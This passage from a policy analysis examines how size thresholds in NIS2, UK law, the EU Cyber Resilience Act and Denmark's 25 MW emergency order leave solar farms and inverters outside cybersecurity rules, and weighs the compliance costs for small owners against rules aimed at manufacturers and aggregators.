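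A threshold based on staff and finances can also miss fairly large plants. A 40 MW solar farm in central Europe might produce 40,000 MWh a year and earn €2.4 million at €60 per MWh, and the company that owns it may have no employees. NIS2 would generally not apply to such a farm, which is the size of those that attackers hit in Poland, unless regulators also count the owner's parent company.

The UK threshold of 2 GW is far above the capacity of any British solar farm. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, takes a more useful approach. It covers companies that remotely control 300 MW or more of electrical load through smart appliances, regardless of who owns them. At 5 kW each, that is 60,000 home devices. A similar test for solar would cover every manufacturer large enough to threaten a national grid.

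The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the product, so it covers inverters at even the smallest sites. It will require manufacturers to ship inverters with secure default settings and to fix security flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. But the design rules mostly won't apply to inverters that reach the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. Solar equipment often lasts more than ten years, so European operators will have to plan around older inverters until well into the 2030s.

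### Denmark's 25 MW threshold

Denmark illustrates the gap because its rules for larger companies are strict. A law that took effect in 2025 covers companies and other entities that handle more than 25 MW, according to Evertiq. Energistyrelsen's *Bekendtgørelse om beredskab for elsektoren*, an earlier order on emergency planning, already applied to producers with permits for plants above 25 MW. That order dates from a time when small generators had much less effect on the grid.

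The 2025 order divides companies into five levels. Those at levels 3 to 5 must hold an emergency exercise every year, and those at level 2 every other year. Level 1 companies need a contingency plan but don't have to practice it or carry out the formal risk assessment required of others.

The order generally assesses each legally distinct company separately. Investors often place each solar farm in its own company, so ten 20 MW farms could all fall below the threshold even if one control room ran all 200 MW. Whether the rules apply to them would then depend on whether the company running the control room counts as handling the combined capacity.

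SektorCERT's November 2026 report uses the Polish attack to examine this weakness. Jørgen Christensen of the trade association Green Power Denmark told reporters that weak passwords and missing updates had let the attackers in. CERT Polska's findings broadly fit this, though it couldn't confirm exactly how the attackers got in.

Brian Vad Mathiesen, a professor of energy planning at Denmark's Aalborg University, says a coordinated attack on enough solar systems could cause local power cuts, depending on where the systems are. Evertiq's account of the report also says an attack through private solar is unlikely to cause a nationwide blackout, but doesn't make clear whose judgment that is.

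The judgment is plausible because western Denmark belongs to the continental European grid and eastern Denmark to the Nordic one, so a frequency collapse in one half would not automatically spread to the other. But causing a local voltage problem takes far less power than causing a frequency collapse. In the Oahu model, about 16 MW was enough to push voltage below its limit, and a single Danish site can be larger than that and still be exempt. The judgment also covers only private systems, while an attack through a manufacturer's cloud might reach commercial farms at the same time.

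Søren Maigaard, who heads SektorCERT, says AI is one reason the threat is changing quickly. He wants security work to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker can gain. That is hard at exempt sites, because AI is reducing attackers' costs and no rule requires owners to raise them.

### The burden on small owners

The main objection to lowering the thresholds is that security rules would cost small owners a much larger share of their revenue. Suppose compliance costs €20,000 a year for any site. That is less than 1 percent of revenue for the 40 MW farm above, but a third for a 1 MW solar installation that earns €60,000, and its owner might decide not to build it. A slowdown in construction would particularly affect the United States, where solar and storage made up nearly 80 percent of the capacity added in 2025, according to SEIA's *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar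 & Storage Industry* (2026).

Danish companies raised similar concerns before the 2025 order took effect. Energistyrelsen's *Høringsnotat vedr. udkast til bekendtgørelse om modstandsdygtighed og beredskab i energisektoren* (2025) summarizes their comments and the agency's replies. The Confederation of Danish Industry and the farming association worried about competitiveness, and several organizations expected higher energy prices. Others asked the agency to keep the requirements proportionate to the threat.

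The agency replied that it didn't expect a significant effect on competitiveness and that companies should weigh the costs against those of an interrupted supply. It considered the EU's rules insufficient because negotiators had written them before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It agreed to let companies base more of their measures on their own risk assessments but kept some specific requirements, partly because loosely worded rules had previously made it hard to ensure that companies did what the law intended.

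The Danish hydrogen association proposed basing thresholds on the energy a plant produces instead of its capacity, because plants run for different numbers of hours. This would have weakened the rules for solar. Energy might be a fairer measure of a plant's contribution to supply, but it would badly understate solar's importance for security. A 25 MW solar farm that produces 25,000 MWh a year generates as much energy as a 3 MW plant running almost constantly, but an attacker who disconnects the solar farm at noon can remove up to 25 MW.

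Cost is a strong objection to rules that give every small owner the duties of a power plant, but a much weaker one to rules for manufacturers and aggregators, which can spread the expense over a whole fleet. If a manufacturer spent €5 million a year to secure a cloud that serves 500,000 homes, it would spend €10 per home a year. Installers would still have some work at each site, but setting a unique password and keeping an inverter off the public internet take minutes when they are already there.
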